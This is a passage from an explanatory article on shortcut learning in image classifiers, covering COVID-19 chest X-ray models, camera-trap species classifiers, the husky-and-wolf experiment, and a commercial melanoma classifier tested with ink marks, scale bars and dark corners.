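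φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

Here *f* is the model's output, *x′* is a randomly chosen COVID-negative training image and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The method blends the image of interest with a negative image in random proportions, measures how strongly each pixel of the blend affects the output, and averages the results over many negative images.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, the edges and corners of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. In the GitHub images, they highlighted arrows and other annotations, which images from the other sources did not have.

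Saliency maps explain one image at a time. To find differences between whole classes, the researchers trained two generative networks, one to make negative X-rays look positive and one to do the reverse. They trained two more networks to distinguish generated images from real ones, and penalized the generators when converting an image to the other class and back did not restore the original. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of the disease. But they also added or removed markers and annotations and changed the brightness of the image borders. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the new class, so the generators had changed features that the classifiers used.

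Finally, they edited images by hand. When they swapped the left-right markers of one positive and one negative X-ray, the negative image's predicted chance of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%, while the positive image's fell only from 99.995% to 98.7%. Both changes were much larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images, raised the predicted chance from about 0.001% to 0.8%.

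Because the edits left the lungs unchanged, they are the best evidence that networks trained on whole images used these cues. They also show that no single cue decided every case, since the positive image was still classified as positive with the wrong marker, and the negative image was still classified as negative after its shoulders were moved.

### Cues that varied within a source

A source such as PadChest had only one label, but its images were not all alike. Some patients were older, some were women, and technicians took some X-rays from the front (anterior-posterior, or AP) and others from the back (posterior-anterior, or PA). They often use the AP view for patients too ill to stand. DeGrave and colleagues' summary of the data gives these figures for each source:

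| | ChestX-ray14 (negative) | GitHub repository (mostly positive) | PadChest (negative) | BIMCV-COVID-19+ (positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AP view** | 40.0% | 26.0% | 4.7% | 58.1% |
| **Women** | 43.5% | 35.8% | 50.9% | 43.2% |
| **Mean age** | 46.9 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 61.2 |

Some images did conflict with these cues. In Dataset II, 4,557 negatives had the AP view and 668 positives had the PA view, so 5,225 images contradict the rule that AP images are positive for COVID-19 and PA images are negative. Classifying by view alone would still give an AUROC of about 0.77.

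A developer could have held back some of these images for testing, but they would not have exposed reliance on the source, because every AP negative still comes from PadChest and every PA positive from BIMCV-COVID-19+. A network that recognised the two sources by their markers would rank these conflicting examples almost perfectly and appear free of shortcuts, so counterexamples to one cue are of limited use when the data contain none for another.

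The view is also associated with opposite labels in the two datasets, with AP images more common among the negatives in Dataset I and among the positives in Dataset II. A network that learned to use the view in one dataset would be misled by it in the other, and the same is true of age. Part of the drop in external AUROC could therefore come from cues that reversed as well as cues that disappeared, so the size of the drop does not directly measure how much the networks relied on shortcuts.

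Other cues may also have raised the external scores. DeGrave and colleagues note that the networks could recognise a patient's sex and the view almost as well in the other dataset as in their own, so a shortcut based on them could still work in an external test. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Sex alone can't have contributed much, because men were only slightly more common among the positives, and it would give an AUROC of about 0.54 in either dataset. Position is more plausible, because the average images show a similar difference in both datasets. No one has counted how many positives and negatives had their shoulders at the top of the image, although there were probably some exceptions.

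### X-rays without lungs

Maguolo and Nanni had already shown how much information about an image's source lay outside the lungs. They took images from ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, the Kaggle children's archive and the GitHub repository, and resized them so that the shorter side was 360 pixels. They blacked out a central square of 300 by 300 pixels, which hid most of the lungs, and trained AlexNet, an older image network, to identify the source.

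The AUROC for separating any two of the three archives was 0.999. It ranged from 0.928 to 0.993 for separating the COVID-19 repository from an archive. Evening out the contrast and cropping the images to similar proportions lowered these scores only slightly, to between 0.921 and 0.974. In a collection where the source determines the label, a network could therefore identify COVID-19 accurately without most of the lungs in view.

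They next trained networks to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, still with the centre blacked out, but left one archive out of training and used it to supply the negatives for the test:

| Archive left out of training | AUROC, patients kept together | AUROC, uploading doctors kept together |
|---|---|---|
| **ChestX-ray14** | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| **CheXpert** | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| **Kaggle children's X-rays** | 0.42 | 0.36 |

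The networks labelled nearly every test image as COVID-19. Maguolo and Nanni suggest that the repository had no distinctive look because its images were uploaded from all over the world, whereas each archive did have one. The networks would then have learned to recognise the archives and to label everything else COVID-19. Children's X-rays looked least like the two archives used in training, which would explain the scores below 0.5.

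Leaving one source of negatives out of training creates counterexamples to this rule, because the test negatives then come from an archive the network was not trained on. This requires no new labels, and any developer with at least two archives of negatives could have done it. The test cannot detect the opposite error, missing COVID-19 in an X-ray that resembles ChestX-ray14, because such an X-ray would have to come from the hospital that supplied ChestX-ray14, after the disease appeared.

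Like Bissoto and colleagues' images with hidden lesions, the blacked-out images show that the cue is enough to predict the label, but they don't show that a network trained on whole images depends on it. When no conflicting example exists, finding out whether a model uses the shortcut requires edited images or images from other sources.

### Networks trained on whole images

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, came closer to answering that by training networks on whole images and then testing them on images with the lungs removed. Their 93,203 X-rays came from PadChest and were labelled for five conditions, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs (effusion), but not COVID-19. They also trained separate networks on images without the lungs and images with only the lungs, and tested every network on every kind of image.

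Networks trained and tested on X-rays with a rectangle enclosing the lungs removed still reached an AUROC of at least 0.74 for each condition. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view scored between 0.60 and 0.77, so those three variables cannot explain all of the networks' performance.

For all five conditions, the networks trained on whole images did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs. On the lung-only images, their scores for pneumonia, effusion and one other condition were close to chance. This suggests that they relied heavily on what lay outside the lungs. Some of that may be medically relevant, because removing the lungs along their outline leaves the heart in place and may leave some of the fluid from an effusion. The edited images are also unlike any in training, which could by itself disrupt a network that normally uses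 the lungs.

A radiology resident found two of the 35 cases of disease in images without lungs, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. Any medical evidence left in the images was therefore hard for a person to use. Networks trained on images without lungs scored only 0.51 to 0.63 on whole images from ChestX-ray14, so most of what they had learned was specific to PadChest.

In one case from the same study, masking gave a falsely reassuring result because hiding a region cannot reveal a shortcut inside it. Doctors diagnose glaucoma, an eye disease, partly from the proportions of the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. With the disc removed from 1,345 eye photographs, networks scored 0.58 or less, as they should if they normally use it. But when Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in only the glaucoma images, a network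 trained only on discs separated the two groups perfectly. It had apparently learned to use the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma.

### How common the problem was

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for COVID-19 imaging models published or posted between January and October 2020. They found 415 relevant papers, reviewed in detail the 61 that documented their methods well enough, and judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use.

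Sixteen of the 61 papers took their negatives from the children's pneumonia archive, often without mentioning that the patients were between one and five years old. Roberts and colleagues warn that a network trained this way may merely distinguish children from adults. Only 22 of the 61 papers were about diagnosing COVID-19 from X-rays, so probably more than half of those used the archive. The review doesn't give the total number of papers that took their positives and negatives from different sources, but it is at least 16.

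In 47 of the 61 papers, researchers tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data, so few would have noticed the problem. Even an apparently independent test could fail to reveal it, because people had merged existing collections and released them under new names. Roberts and colleagues call these "Frankenstein datasets". In one paper, researchers unknowingly ran their external test on a collection that contained their own training data.

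In *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images*, Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues (2023) examined 19 COVID-19 datasets and also criticised careless mixing of datasets. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a 2026 overview, notes that public X-ray collections for other diseases have the same problem.

Some collections avoided the problem of one label per source. Castiglioni and colleagues trained a classifier on a private set of 250 positives and 250 negatives that Maguolo and Nanni consider free of it. Its AUROC was 0.80, far below the near-perfect scores from mixed collections. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study supply both positives and negatives. Every source would then have images with each label, but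 the pneumonia study shows that a network can still use the hospital to predict the label if the disease is much more common at one hospital than at another.

A network trained on COVIDGR, a Spanish collection, had a reported accuracy of 97% on severe cases, 88% on moderate ones and 66% on mild ones, and it could not learn to recognise patients without symptoms. There is no obvious reason why a network that relied on the source of the positives would do worse on milder cases.

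### Whether an affected model reached hospitals

COVID-Net is the one known candidate for clinical use. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where DeGrave and colleagues worked, reported evidence that multiple hospitals had deployed it, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test and hospitals were wary of liability.

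In their main experiments, DeGrave and colleagues trained their own networks on similar data instead of testing the copy of COVID-Net that hospitals received, partly because researchers tend to publish instructions for building a model rather than the model itself. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined COVIDx, the collection made for COVID-Net, using networks that each respond to one property of an image. It found that sharpness and contrast differed between COVIDx's positives and negatives. Neither difference appeared in three collections that medical professionals had curated. COVID-Net could therefore have learned these shortcuts from its training data, but there is no record of a patient whose diagnosis depended on them.

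## Tests at new locations in wildlife photographs

Biologists monitor wild animals with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take pictures when something warm or moving passes in front of them. One camera may take thousands of photographs of the same rocks and bushes. Animals keep to certain places, so each camera also photographs its own mix of species. A network that recognises the background can therefore guess the animal from it, much as a network could use the hospital to predict pneumonia when rates differed between hospitals.

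Unlike the sources in the COVID-19 collections, a wildlife camera rarely supplies pictures with only one label. It usually photographs several species, and wind or rising heat often triggers it when no animal is there. The training data therefore contain many pictures that contradict a rule such as "this clearing means a coyote". A test at a new location can add pictures of coyotes in a place that the training data don't show. Most of the networks in this section are research models, but a few, including MegaDetector and SpeciesNet, are used in wildlife surveys.

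### Twenty cameras in the southwestern United States

The standard experiment is by Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They used 57,864 images of 15 animal classes from 20 cameras, a subset of *Caltech Camera Traps*, which has 243,187 images from 140 locations. Ten cameras supplied the training images, and the other ten were only for testing and validation:

| | Cameras | Images |
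|---|---|---|
| **Training** | 10 | 13,553 |
| **Validation, same cameras** | the same 10 | 3,484 |
| **Test, same cameras** | the same 10 | 15,827 |
| **Validation, new camera** | 1 | 1,725 |
| **Test, new cameras** | 9 | 23,275 |

At the ten training cameras, the test images came from odd days of the month and the training images from even days. This kept nearly identical photographs from a single burst from appearing in both sets.

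The researchers trained Inception v3, a standard network, to name the animal. They tried it on whole photographs, with and without "empty" as an extra class, and on photographs cropped to a box that a person had drawn around the animal. The error rates were:

| What the network classified | Same cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole image, 15 animal classes** | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| **Whole image, with "empty" as a 16th class** | 20.8% | 41.1% |
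| **Cropped animal** | 8.1% | 19.6% |

In each case the error rate roughly doubled at the new cameras.

They also trained detectors, which draw a box around any animal without naming its species. Average precision, which combines how many animals a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct, fell from about 77% at the training cameras to 70% or 71% at the new ones, depending on the network. Detectors may transfer better than species classifiers because most of each photograph lies outside the box, so every training image penalises a detector for treating that background as an animal, while a classifier gets only one label for the whole picture.

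### Counting species by location

A rule such as "this background means a deer" conflicts with photographs from the same camera that have other labels and with photographs of deer from other cameras.

Images from the same camera commonly have different labels. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) lists images and classes for each camera it used. In one group of 32 cameras, each camera photographed between 7 and 17 classes, with a median of 12.

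The proportions can still be very uneven. TerraIncognita, a popular benchmark, uses four of the Caltech cameras and ten classes. *On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond* (2022) reports that the largest combination of camera and class has 4,455 images and the smallest has none. *Soft Prompt Generation for Domain Generalization* (2024) gives the cameras' totals as 9,736, 3,970, 5,883 and 4,741 images. The largest combination must come from one of the three cameras with more than 4,455 images, so a single class makes up 46%, 76% or 94% of that camera's images, depending on which camera it is. Even at 94%, the camera would still have 286 images of other classes.

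There is less information about how many cameras photographed each species. The Caltech website plots the mix of classes at each location but doesn't give numbers. Its image records list the camera and the class, so anyone could count the species that appear at only one location and calculate what share of a species' images comes from the location with the most images of it.

Some species occur at few sites. *The iWildCam 2020 Competition Dataset* (2020) covers 276 species at 552 locations around the world, and *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021) covers 206 species at 414 locations. Both assign whole locations to either training or testing, and in both, some species appear only in the training set. *Bag of Tricks for Long-Tail Visual Recognition of Animal Species* (2022) had to drop classes for the same reason. A species missing from the test set may still occur at several training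 cameras, so these cases do not show how many species are confined to one camera.

### Forty-four deer

Deer are a useful example because Beery, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes*, examined them closely. The 13,553 training images from the 20-camera experiment include only 44 deer. If the cue is "one of the training cameras that photographed deer", the table is:

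| | Deer | No deer |
|---|---|---|
| **Cameras that photographed deer** | 44 | part of the other 13,509 |
| **Anywhere else** | 0 | the rest of the 13,509 |

Every species has zero counterexamples in training because of how the cue is defined. If many training cameras photographed a species, their images contradict a rule based on any single background, but nothing in training contradicts the rule that the species occurs only against backgrounds where it has already appeared. The correlation is one-sided, and more images from the same cameras will change that only if the species appears at a camera that had not photographed it before.

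Beery, Liu and colleagues found that deer repeated their habits so closely that almost every deer in the test images from the training cameras had a close match in the training set, even though the images were taken on different days. The test images from new cameras contained no deer, so the increase in error that Beery, Van Horn and Perona measured does not cover them. Beery, Liu and colleagues later filled this gap by drawing boxes on about 16,000 more images from 65 other Caltech cameras, including about 6,000 deer.

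A network trained on the original images misclassified about 78% of cropped deer at new cameras. To see whether it had memorised the deer together with their surroundings, the researchers cut out the 44 deer by hand and pasted them at random onto empty frames, making 100,000 new training images. The error fell considerably at new cameras and to 6% at the training cameras. Repeating the original deer images made the network perform worse than leaving the data unchanged, so the improvement did not come from training on deer more often.

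This is good evidence that the surroundings mattered even after cropping. But some of the empty frames came from the test cameras, so the network may also have learned those backgrounds. The best combination, half pasted deer and half computer-generated scenes with deer, still misclassified 36% of the deer at new cameras. Forty-four photographs show only a few poses and lighting conditions, and pasting the deer onto new backgrounds does not add more.

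Adding too many counterexamples for one species can also increase errors on others. Adding 1.4 million computer-generated images of deer reduced the error on real deer at new cameras by 88%, but raised the average error on the other species by 13% because the network classified too many animals as deer.

### Photographs with no animal in them

False triggers produce useful conflicting examples, because an empty frame shows the same background, often in the same light, without the animal. About 70% of the images in the Caltech collection are labeled as empty, according to the *Labeled Information Library of Alexandria* (LILA), the online archive that hosts it. The share is about half in the 2020 and 2021 iWildCam collections.

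A developer could run a trained species classifier on the empty frames from each camera. A classifier with no "empty" class has to name an animal for every frame. If it confidently names the species most common at that camera, it must be relying on the background. The test needs no expert to identify species and no photographs from new places.

Empty frames are less effective at preventing the shortcut during training. They contradict the rule "this background means a deer", but not the rule "any animal against this background is a deer". A network could learn to detect whether an animal is present and then use the background to identify the species. Only photographs of other species at the same camera contradict the second rule.

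The results fit this reasoning. In the 2018 experiment, the error at new cameras was 41.0% without the "empty" class and 41.1% with it. The comparison is imperfect, partly because it is unclear how many empty frames were used in training. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (Vyskočil and Picek, 2024) reports that the training set has no empty images, although the test sets do.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for models that have to work under new conditions, provides a larger example. Its wildlife benchmark has 203,029 images from 323 iWildCam cameras, and about a third of the images are empty. The researchers trained a network on 129,809 images from 243 cameras, then tested it on images from the same cameras on other days and from 48 new cameras. Its macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and weights all species equally, was 47.0 at the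 training cameras and 31.0 at the new ones, so a large supply of empty images did not remove the gap.

### What a drop at new cameras can prove

A higher error rate at new cameras proves that the test at the old ones was too optimistic, but not that the network used the background, because several other things change between cameras. *WILDS* lists lighting, colour, camera angle, vegetation and the mix of species. An animal may also pass closer to one camera than another, filling the frame at one site and covering only a few pixels at another.

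Night photographs are harder to classify, so a larger share of them could have lowered the scores at new cameras. In the deer study, night images made up 49% of the training set, 53% of the test images from the training cameras and 56% of those from new cameras. The three-point difference between the two test sets is unlikely to explain much of the drop.

The mix of species and empty frames can have a larger effect. In *WILDS*, the network's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 71.6% between the two test sets. Between the two validation sets, which used a different group of new cameras, it fell from 82.5% to 62.7%. The researchers attribute part of the difference between the two groups of new cameras to how many of their images were empty. A developer who looked only at accuracy could therefore have found a drop of 4 or 20 percentage points, depending on which new cameras were in the test.

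Images from new cameras may also be harder to classify. To check this, researchers can train a second network on images from those cameras and test it on images the same cameras took on other days. If it also does badly, the locations are difficult, and the original network's low score is not good evidence of a shortcut. *WILDS* did not make this comparison for the wildlife images. It argued that randomly dividing so many cameras into groups should have made the groups about equally difficult, but it also found large differences between cameras and recommended the comparison for future work.

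They concluded that the network had probably overfitted to particular species in particular places. Training methods that used the camera labels to discourage this did not help much. The best of them, CORAL, is designed to make the network's internal features similar across cameras. It raised macro F1 at new cameras only from 31.0 to 32.8 and lowered it at the training cameras from 47.0 to 43.5. Another method, designed to find a rule that works equally well at every camera, cut the score at new cameras to 15.1.

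### Cropping or erasing the background

Changing the input gives more direct evidence. Vyskočil and Picek used the Caltech data to compare networks trained on whole images, on images cropped around the animal, and on cropped images with the remaining background erased. MegaDetector found the animals, and Segment Anything, a general tool for outlining objects, separated them from the background. The first percentage in each cell is accuracy at the training cameras, and the second is accuracy at a new one:

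| Network | Whole image | Cropped | Cropped, background erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BEiT** | 84.4% / 54.4% | 89.6% / 75.2% | 87.3% / 70.8% |
| **BEiTV2** | 85.9% / 53.0% | 90.1% / 75.0% | 89.2% / 75.5% |
| **EfficientViT** | 83.5% / 60.4% | 87.2% / 76.9% | 85.5% / 74.2% |

Cropping cut the gap between old and new cameras by about half, from 23–33 percentage points to 10–15. Erasing the rest of the background did not consistently reduce it further. The remaining gap of 11–17 points suggests that background pixels were not the whole problem. However, Segment Anything was less reliable on small animals and infrared photographs, so some of the remaining errors may come from bad outlines.

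Cropping hides the background but also enlarges the animal, which is why accuracy rose at the training cameras too. In the 2018 experiment, cropping narrowed the gap between the error rates at new and training cameras from 22 percentage points to 11, but the ratio between them rose from 2.2 to 2.4. The network therefore appears less dependent on location after cropping if one compares the gap, but not if one compares the ratio.

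The new-camera figures in the 2024 study come from the validation part of the benchmark, which contains only one new camera. That camera may be unusual, so the results might not hold at the nine test cameras.

The differences between networks were large. On whole images, ResNeXt-50 had the highest accuracy of the nine networks at the training cameras (86.8%) and the lowest at the new camera (35.8%). A developer who chose a network by its accuracy on held-out images from the training cameras would have picked the least accurate one for the new camera.

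### MegaDetector and SpeciesNet in the field

In keeping with these results, current field software detects animals and identifies their species in separate steps. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, observed that a species classifier's accuracy could fall sharply in a new region because both the backgrounds and the species were new. They proposed using a general detector to find animals in any region, then training a species classifier on a smaller set of local images. That detector became MegaDetector, which marks animals, people and vehicles. *GreenCrossingAI* (2025) calls it the industry standard, though its main use is to discard blank images.

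SpeciesNet adds a classifier with more than 2,000 labels. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes how SpeciesNet filters its predictions by the country where the photograph was taken, and gives a genus, family or broader group when its confidence in the species is low. The country filter uses location explicitly, and unlike a memorised view of one hillside, its information about where animals live remains valid when someone moves the camera to another.

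MegaDetector transfers to new places more easily than species classifiers do. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), which adapts open models to British wildlife, describes identifying species as harder than finding animals and more dependent on the region. It cites a test of camera-trap platforms on users' own images, in which the software generally found a low to moderate share of each species' images. Most users would still have to review the predictions. The test does not show whether backgrounds caused the misses, because the users' species, cameras and image quality may also have differed from those in the training data.

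MegaDetector is also not reliable enough to decide alone that a frame is empty. When Vyskočil and Picek treated every image without a detection as empty, accuracy on the Caltech images was 49% to 50%. It rose to 67% to 68% when they sent the images without detections to a second classifier instead.

Outsiders cannot easily fill in a four-cell table for MegaDetector. *WILDS* left it out of its experiments partly because its training images were not public. Not knowing those images also complicates tests on familiar datasets, because the detector may have trained on images from a camera that is new to the species classifier. Cropping with MegaDetector improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points on American and New Zealand images but only 5 on a private European set. Vyskočil and Picek suspect that the detector had not trained on the European images.

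A classifier's mistakes can have consequences in the field that they don't have in a benchmark. TrailGuard AI, a camera that detects tigers and people, sends an alert about 30 seconds after something triggers it, before anyone has reviewed the image. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* recommends testing such software at unseen sites before deploying it.

### The cow on the beach

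The best-known pictures from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* show cows and are not from camera traps. The paper uses them to introduce the problem. The researchers submitted three photographs to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, and printed the five labels with the highest confidence for each. The labels included "cow" for a cow in a mountain pasture but not for two photographs of cows at the seaside, although one of those was labelled "mammal".

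This illustration uses three pictures and is separate from the experiment with 57,864. Clarifai's service did not put "cow" among its top five labels, but several of the labels it chose, including "water" and "beach", were correct. The other cows were also in different poses and at different distances, so the pictures do not isolate the effect of the beach. Pasting the same cow onto a pasture and a beach would be a better test. There are no published counts of cows on beaches in Clarifai's training data, so the illustration cannot show whether the service lacked counterexamples or had them and still failed.

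### The husky and the wolf

Another famous animal classifier is said to have learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built the model to be bad so they could test whether people would notice the problem, and whether explanations of the model's predictions would help. People often tell the story as if researchers had discovered the mistake in a model they believed was good.

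They trained it on only 20 photographs, which they chose by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Both conflicting cells were therefore empty:

| | Wolf | Husky |
|---|---|---|
| **Snow** | all the wolves | 0 |
| **No snow** | 0 | all the huskies |

The model was a logistic regression, a simple classifier, using features from an early layer of a network Google had already trained. Early layers respond mostly to edges and colours, so the model could recognise snow much more easily than the shape of a wolf's head. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the image and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

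The researchers then showed ten of the model's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the model called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky on snow a wolf. The training data had no counterexamples of either kind.

The participants answered questions about the classifier before and after seeing explanations from LIME, the method the paper introduced. LIME hides different parts of an image, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to identify the parts that most affect it. For the husky on snow, LIME highlighted the snow.

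| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted the model** | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| **Mentioned snow as a possible cue** | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the same students answered the same questions before and after seeing them, and there was no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. Before seeing any explanations, twelve had already suspected that the model was using the snow, based on ten pictures, two of which were counterexamples.

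## Tests of commercial products whose training data are closed

People who test a commercial product from outside usually have no access to its training images, so they cannot fill in any cell of a table like the wolf and husky one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin could complete that table because they had picked the 20 photographs themselves. Outside testers can still add a cue to a test image and see whether the product's answer changes.

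Most of the evidence concerns two products: a melanoma classifier approved for sale in Europe and a chest X-ray system with a version cleared in the United States. Researchers tested both outside routine care, so the results show how the products behave but not whether a shortcut harmed a patient.

### The same moles with and without ink

Moleanalyzer Pro, made by the German company FotoFinder, scores magnified photographs of skin lesions from 0 to 1 and classifies lesions that score above 0.5 as malignant. FotoFinder intends it for dermatologists who want more information before deciding on a biopsy.

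For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), researchers photographed 107 moles and 23 melanomas with and without marks from a surgical pen. They then cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink. The results were:

| Photographs | Sensitivity (melanomas detected) | Specificity (moles correctly cleared) | Moles wrongly flagged | AUROC |
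|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No ink** | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| **Ink** | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| **Ink cropped out** | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the number of false alarms, but the AUROC fell by only 0.047. Every lesion in the second set had ink beside it, so the scores of moles and melanomas rose together, and their ranking, which determines the AUROC, changed much less. A doctor would get more false alarms than the small drop in AUROC suggests, because the cut-off stays at 0.5 whether or not a lesion has ink.

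The photographs also fill all four cells of the table (melanomas and moles, each with and without ink), whatever the training data contained. On the examples where ink and diagnosis conflict, the product detected 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink but wrongly flagged 58 of the 107 moles with ink. It was clearly using the lesion as well as the ink, and the shortcut led to false alarms rather than missed cancers.

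The cropped photographs produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It also cuts away the surrounding skin, which may hold other cues, and makes the lesion fill more of the picture. The comparison between marked and unmarked photographs is therefore better evidence of the ink's effect. Heat maps also linked the blue marks to the false alarms.

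Small differences between photographs of the same lesion can also change the result. Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues measured this in *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, using 2,744 photographs of 385 lesions and varying the zoom and rotation or retaking the picture. Moleanalyzer Pro's classification changed 7.5% of the time. Ink changed the classification of at least 38% of the moles, far more than repeat photography would explain.

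### Scale bars as a test of the ruler story

The Stanford group's remark about rulers, in the letter by Narla and colleagues, was not based on an experiment. *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of scale bars on Moleanalyzer Pro. The team digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers, one at a time, to photographs of 107 moles and 23 melanomas, which made 910 images including the originals.

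Without a scale bar, the product had a sensitivity of 87.0%, a specificity of 87.9% and an AUROC of 0.953. None of the bars changed the sensitivity significantly, but four of them lowered the specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. With the mildest of these four, the product flagged 60 of the 107 moles, and with the worst it flagged all of them.

Two bars also lowered the AUROC significantly, to 0.848 and 0.520. The second figure is close to chance, so with that bar in the image the classifier could barely tell moles from melanomas. Raising every score by a similar amount would have left the AUROC nearly unchanged.

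The other two bars had no significant effect on specificity. The effect of a ruler on this product therefore depends on its design, and a count of "images with rulers" in the training data would not be enough. The count would have to separate the designs, since one may have appeared mostly beside melanomas and another beside both melanomas and benign lesions.

Adding the bars digitally keeps the rest of the photograph the same, which is impossible with a second photograph. However, a pasted bar may not look quite like a real one.

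### Dark corners

In another experiment with Moleanalyzer Pro, researchers added small, medium and large dark corners, like those some dermatoscopes produce, to photographs of 60 malignant and 173 benign lesions. Small and medium corners made little difference. Large ones increased false alarms from 6 to 21, reducing specificity from 96.5% to 87.9%. Sensitivity rose from 90.0% to 96.7%, but that change could be due to chance.

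The AUROC was nearly the same without dark corners (0.961) as with large ones (0.962), so a researcher who looked only at the AUROC would have concluded that the corners had no effect.

Work on models with open training data suggests that suitable training images can remove this kind of problem. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) found that networks learned to ignore dark corners, rather than treat them as a sign of melanoma, when the training set included them. Moleanalyzer Pro may tolerate small corners because its training images included many melanomas and benign lesions with them, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

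### Why paired images cannot fill in the training table

A paired test shows that a cue changes the output. It does not show how often the cue appeared with each diagnosis in training, because very different collections can produce similar responses. Take three invented collections, each with 10,000 melanomas and 110,000 moles:

| Collection | Melanomas with ink | Moles with ink |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4,000 (40%) | 4,400 (4%) |
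| **B** | 400 (4%) | 440 (0.4%) |
| **C** | 0 | 0 |

Ink is ten times as common among melanomas as among moles in both A and B. The absence of ink is also evidence against melanoma, and it is stronger evidence in A, where 40% of melanomas have ink. If ink gave no other information about a lesion and a model matched these frequencies perfectly, adding ink would multiply the lesion's odds of melanoma by 16 in A and by about 10.4 in B. A mole that scored 0.2 without ink (odds of 0.25 to 1) would score 0.80 with ink in A and 0.72 in B, both above the cut-off.

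In both cases, this mole would become a false alarm in the paired test, although A has ten times as many inked moles that contradict the shortcut. Real networks do not match the frequencies perfectly, so the size of the change would not reliably show which collection a model was trained on.

A model trained on collection C could also produce false alarms. The collection contains no images with ink, so training does not determine how the model should respond to it, and the model might mistake blue dye for the blue-grey colour of some melanomas. Because that error would not come from a learned association between ink and cancer, the remedy would be to add both benign and malignant inked lesions rather than to correct an imbalance.

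Two of the six scale bars had no significant effect on specificity, which is some evidence that the classifier does not react to everything unfamiliar. A stronger control would add marks that no clinic uses, in several colours and shapes. If these raised the scores as much as surgical ink does, unfamiliarity would be the more likely explanation.

### What is known about the melanoma product's training images

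The ink study describes a training set of more than 120,000 images, and the scale-bar study one of more than 150,000. These totals don't show how many images contained ink marks or scale bars. To explain their result, the researchers who tested ink suggested that marks may have been more common in the melanoma training images, but they gave no count to support this.

Some of the testers had ties to the product's developers. *Man against machine reloaded*, by Haenssle, Fink and colleagues, explains that a consortium of companies and academics developed the prototype and that Haenssle took part. Haenssle also co-wrote the scale-bar study. These ties make it less likely that the unfavourable results reflect hostility to the product, but even testers who had them published no table of cues.

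FotoFinder's manual for version 6.1 (2024) is more specific about skin colour. The algorithm was trained on images of Fitzpatrick skin types I to III, the lighter half of a six-point scale, and the manual tells doctors not to use the score on darker skin because nobody has assessed its accuracy there. A similarly useful disclosure about ink would give the percentage of malignant training images that contain ink and the percentage of benign ones that do.

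Instead, the manual deals with cues by restricting use. Doctors should not request a score for a lesion on a hairy area or within 30 mm of "contaminations or markings", such as tattoos. The manual also lists ignoring such requirements as foreseeable misuse. A heat map can help doctors see whether something other than the lesion affected the score, but only the online version provides one.

Scale bars are not named among these exclusions. According to the manual, one of FotoFinder's own lens attachments puts a scale in the picture, which doctors can use for calibration. Winkler and colleagues had recommended avoiding scale bars in images meant for analysis unless the maker or user had countered their effects. The newer version may handle them better, and the attachment's scale may not resemble the bars that caused trouble in 2021. A paired test with that attachment would show whether its scale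 affects the current version's results.

Researchers can also test the product on public archives. Haenssle and colleagues ran it on two sets from the ISIC archive, of 1,100 and 1,511 images, and obtained AUROCs of 0.939 and 0.926. These scores do not rule out shortcuts, because rulers are also more common beside cancers in ISIC. *Skin Deep Unlearning* labelled rulers and ink in tens of thousands of ISIC images. A licence holder could use those labels to compare false-alarm rates on benign lesions with and without each cue, using real marks instead of digital ones.

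### A chest X-ray system that learned to label drains

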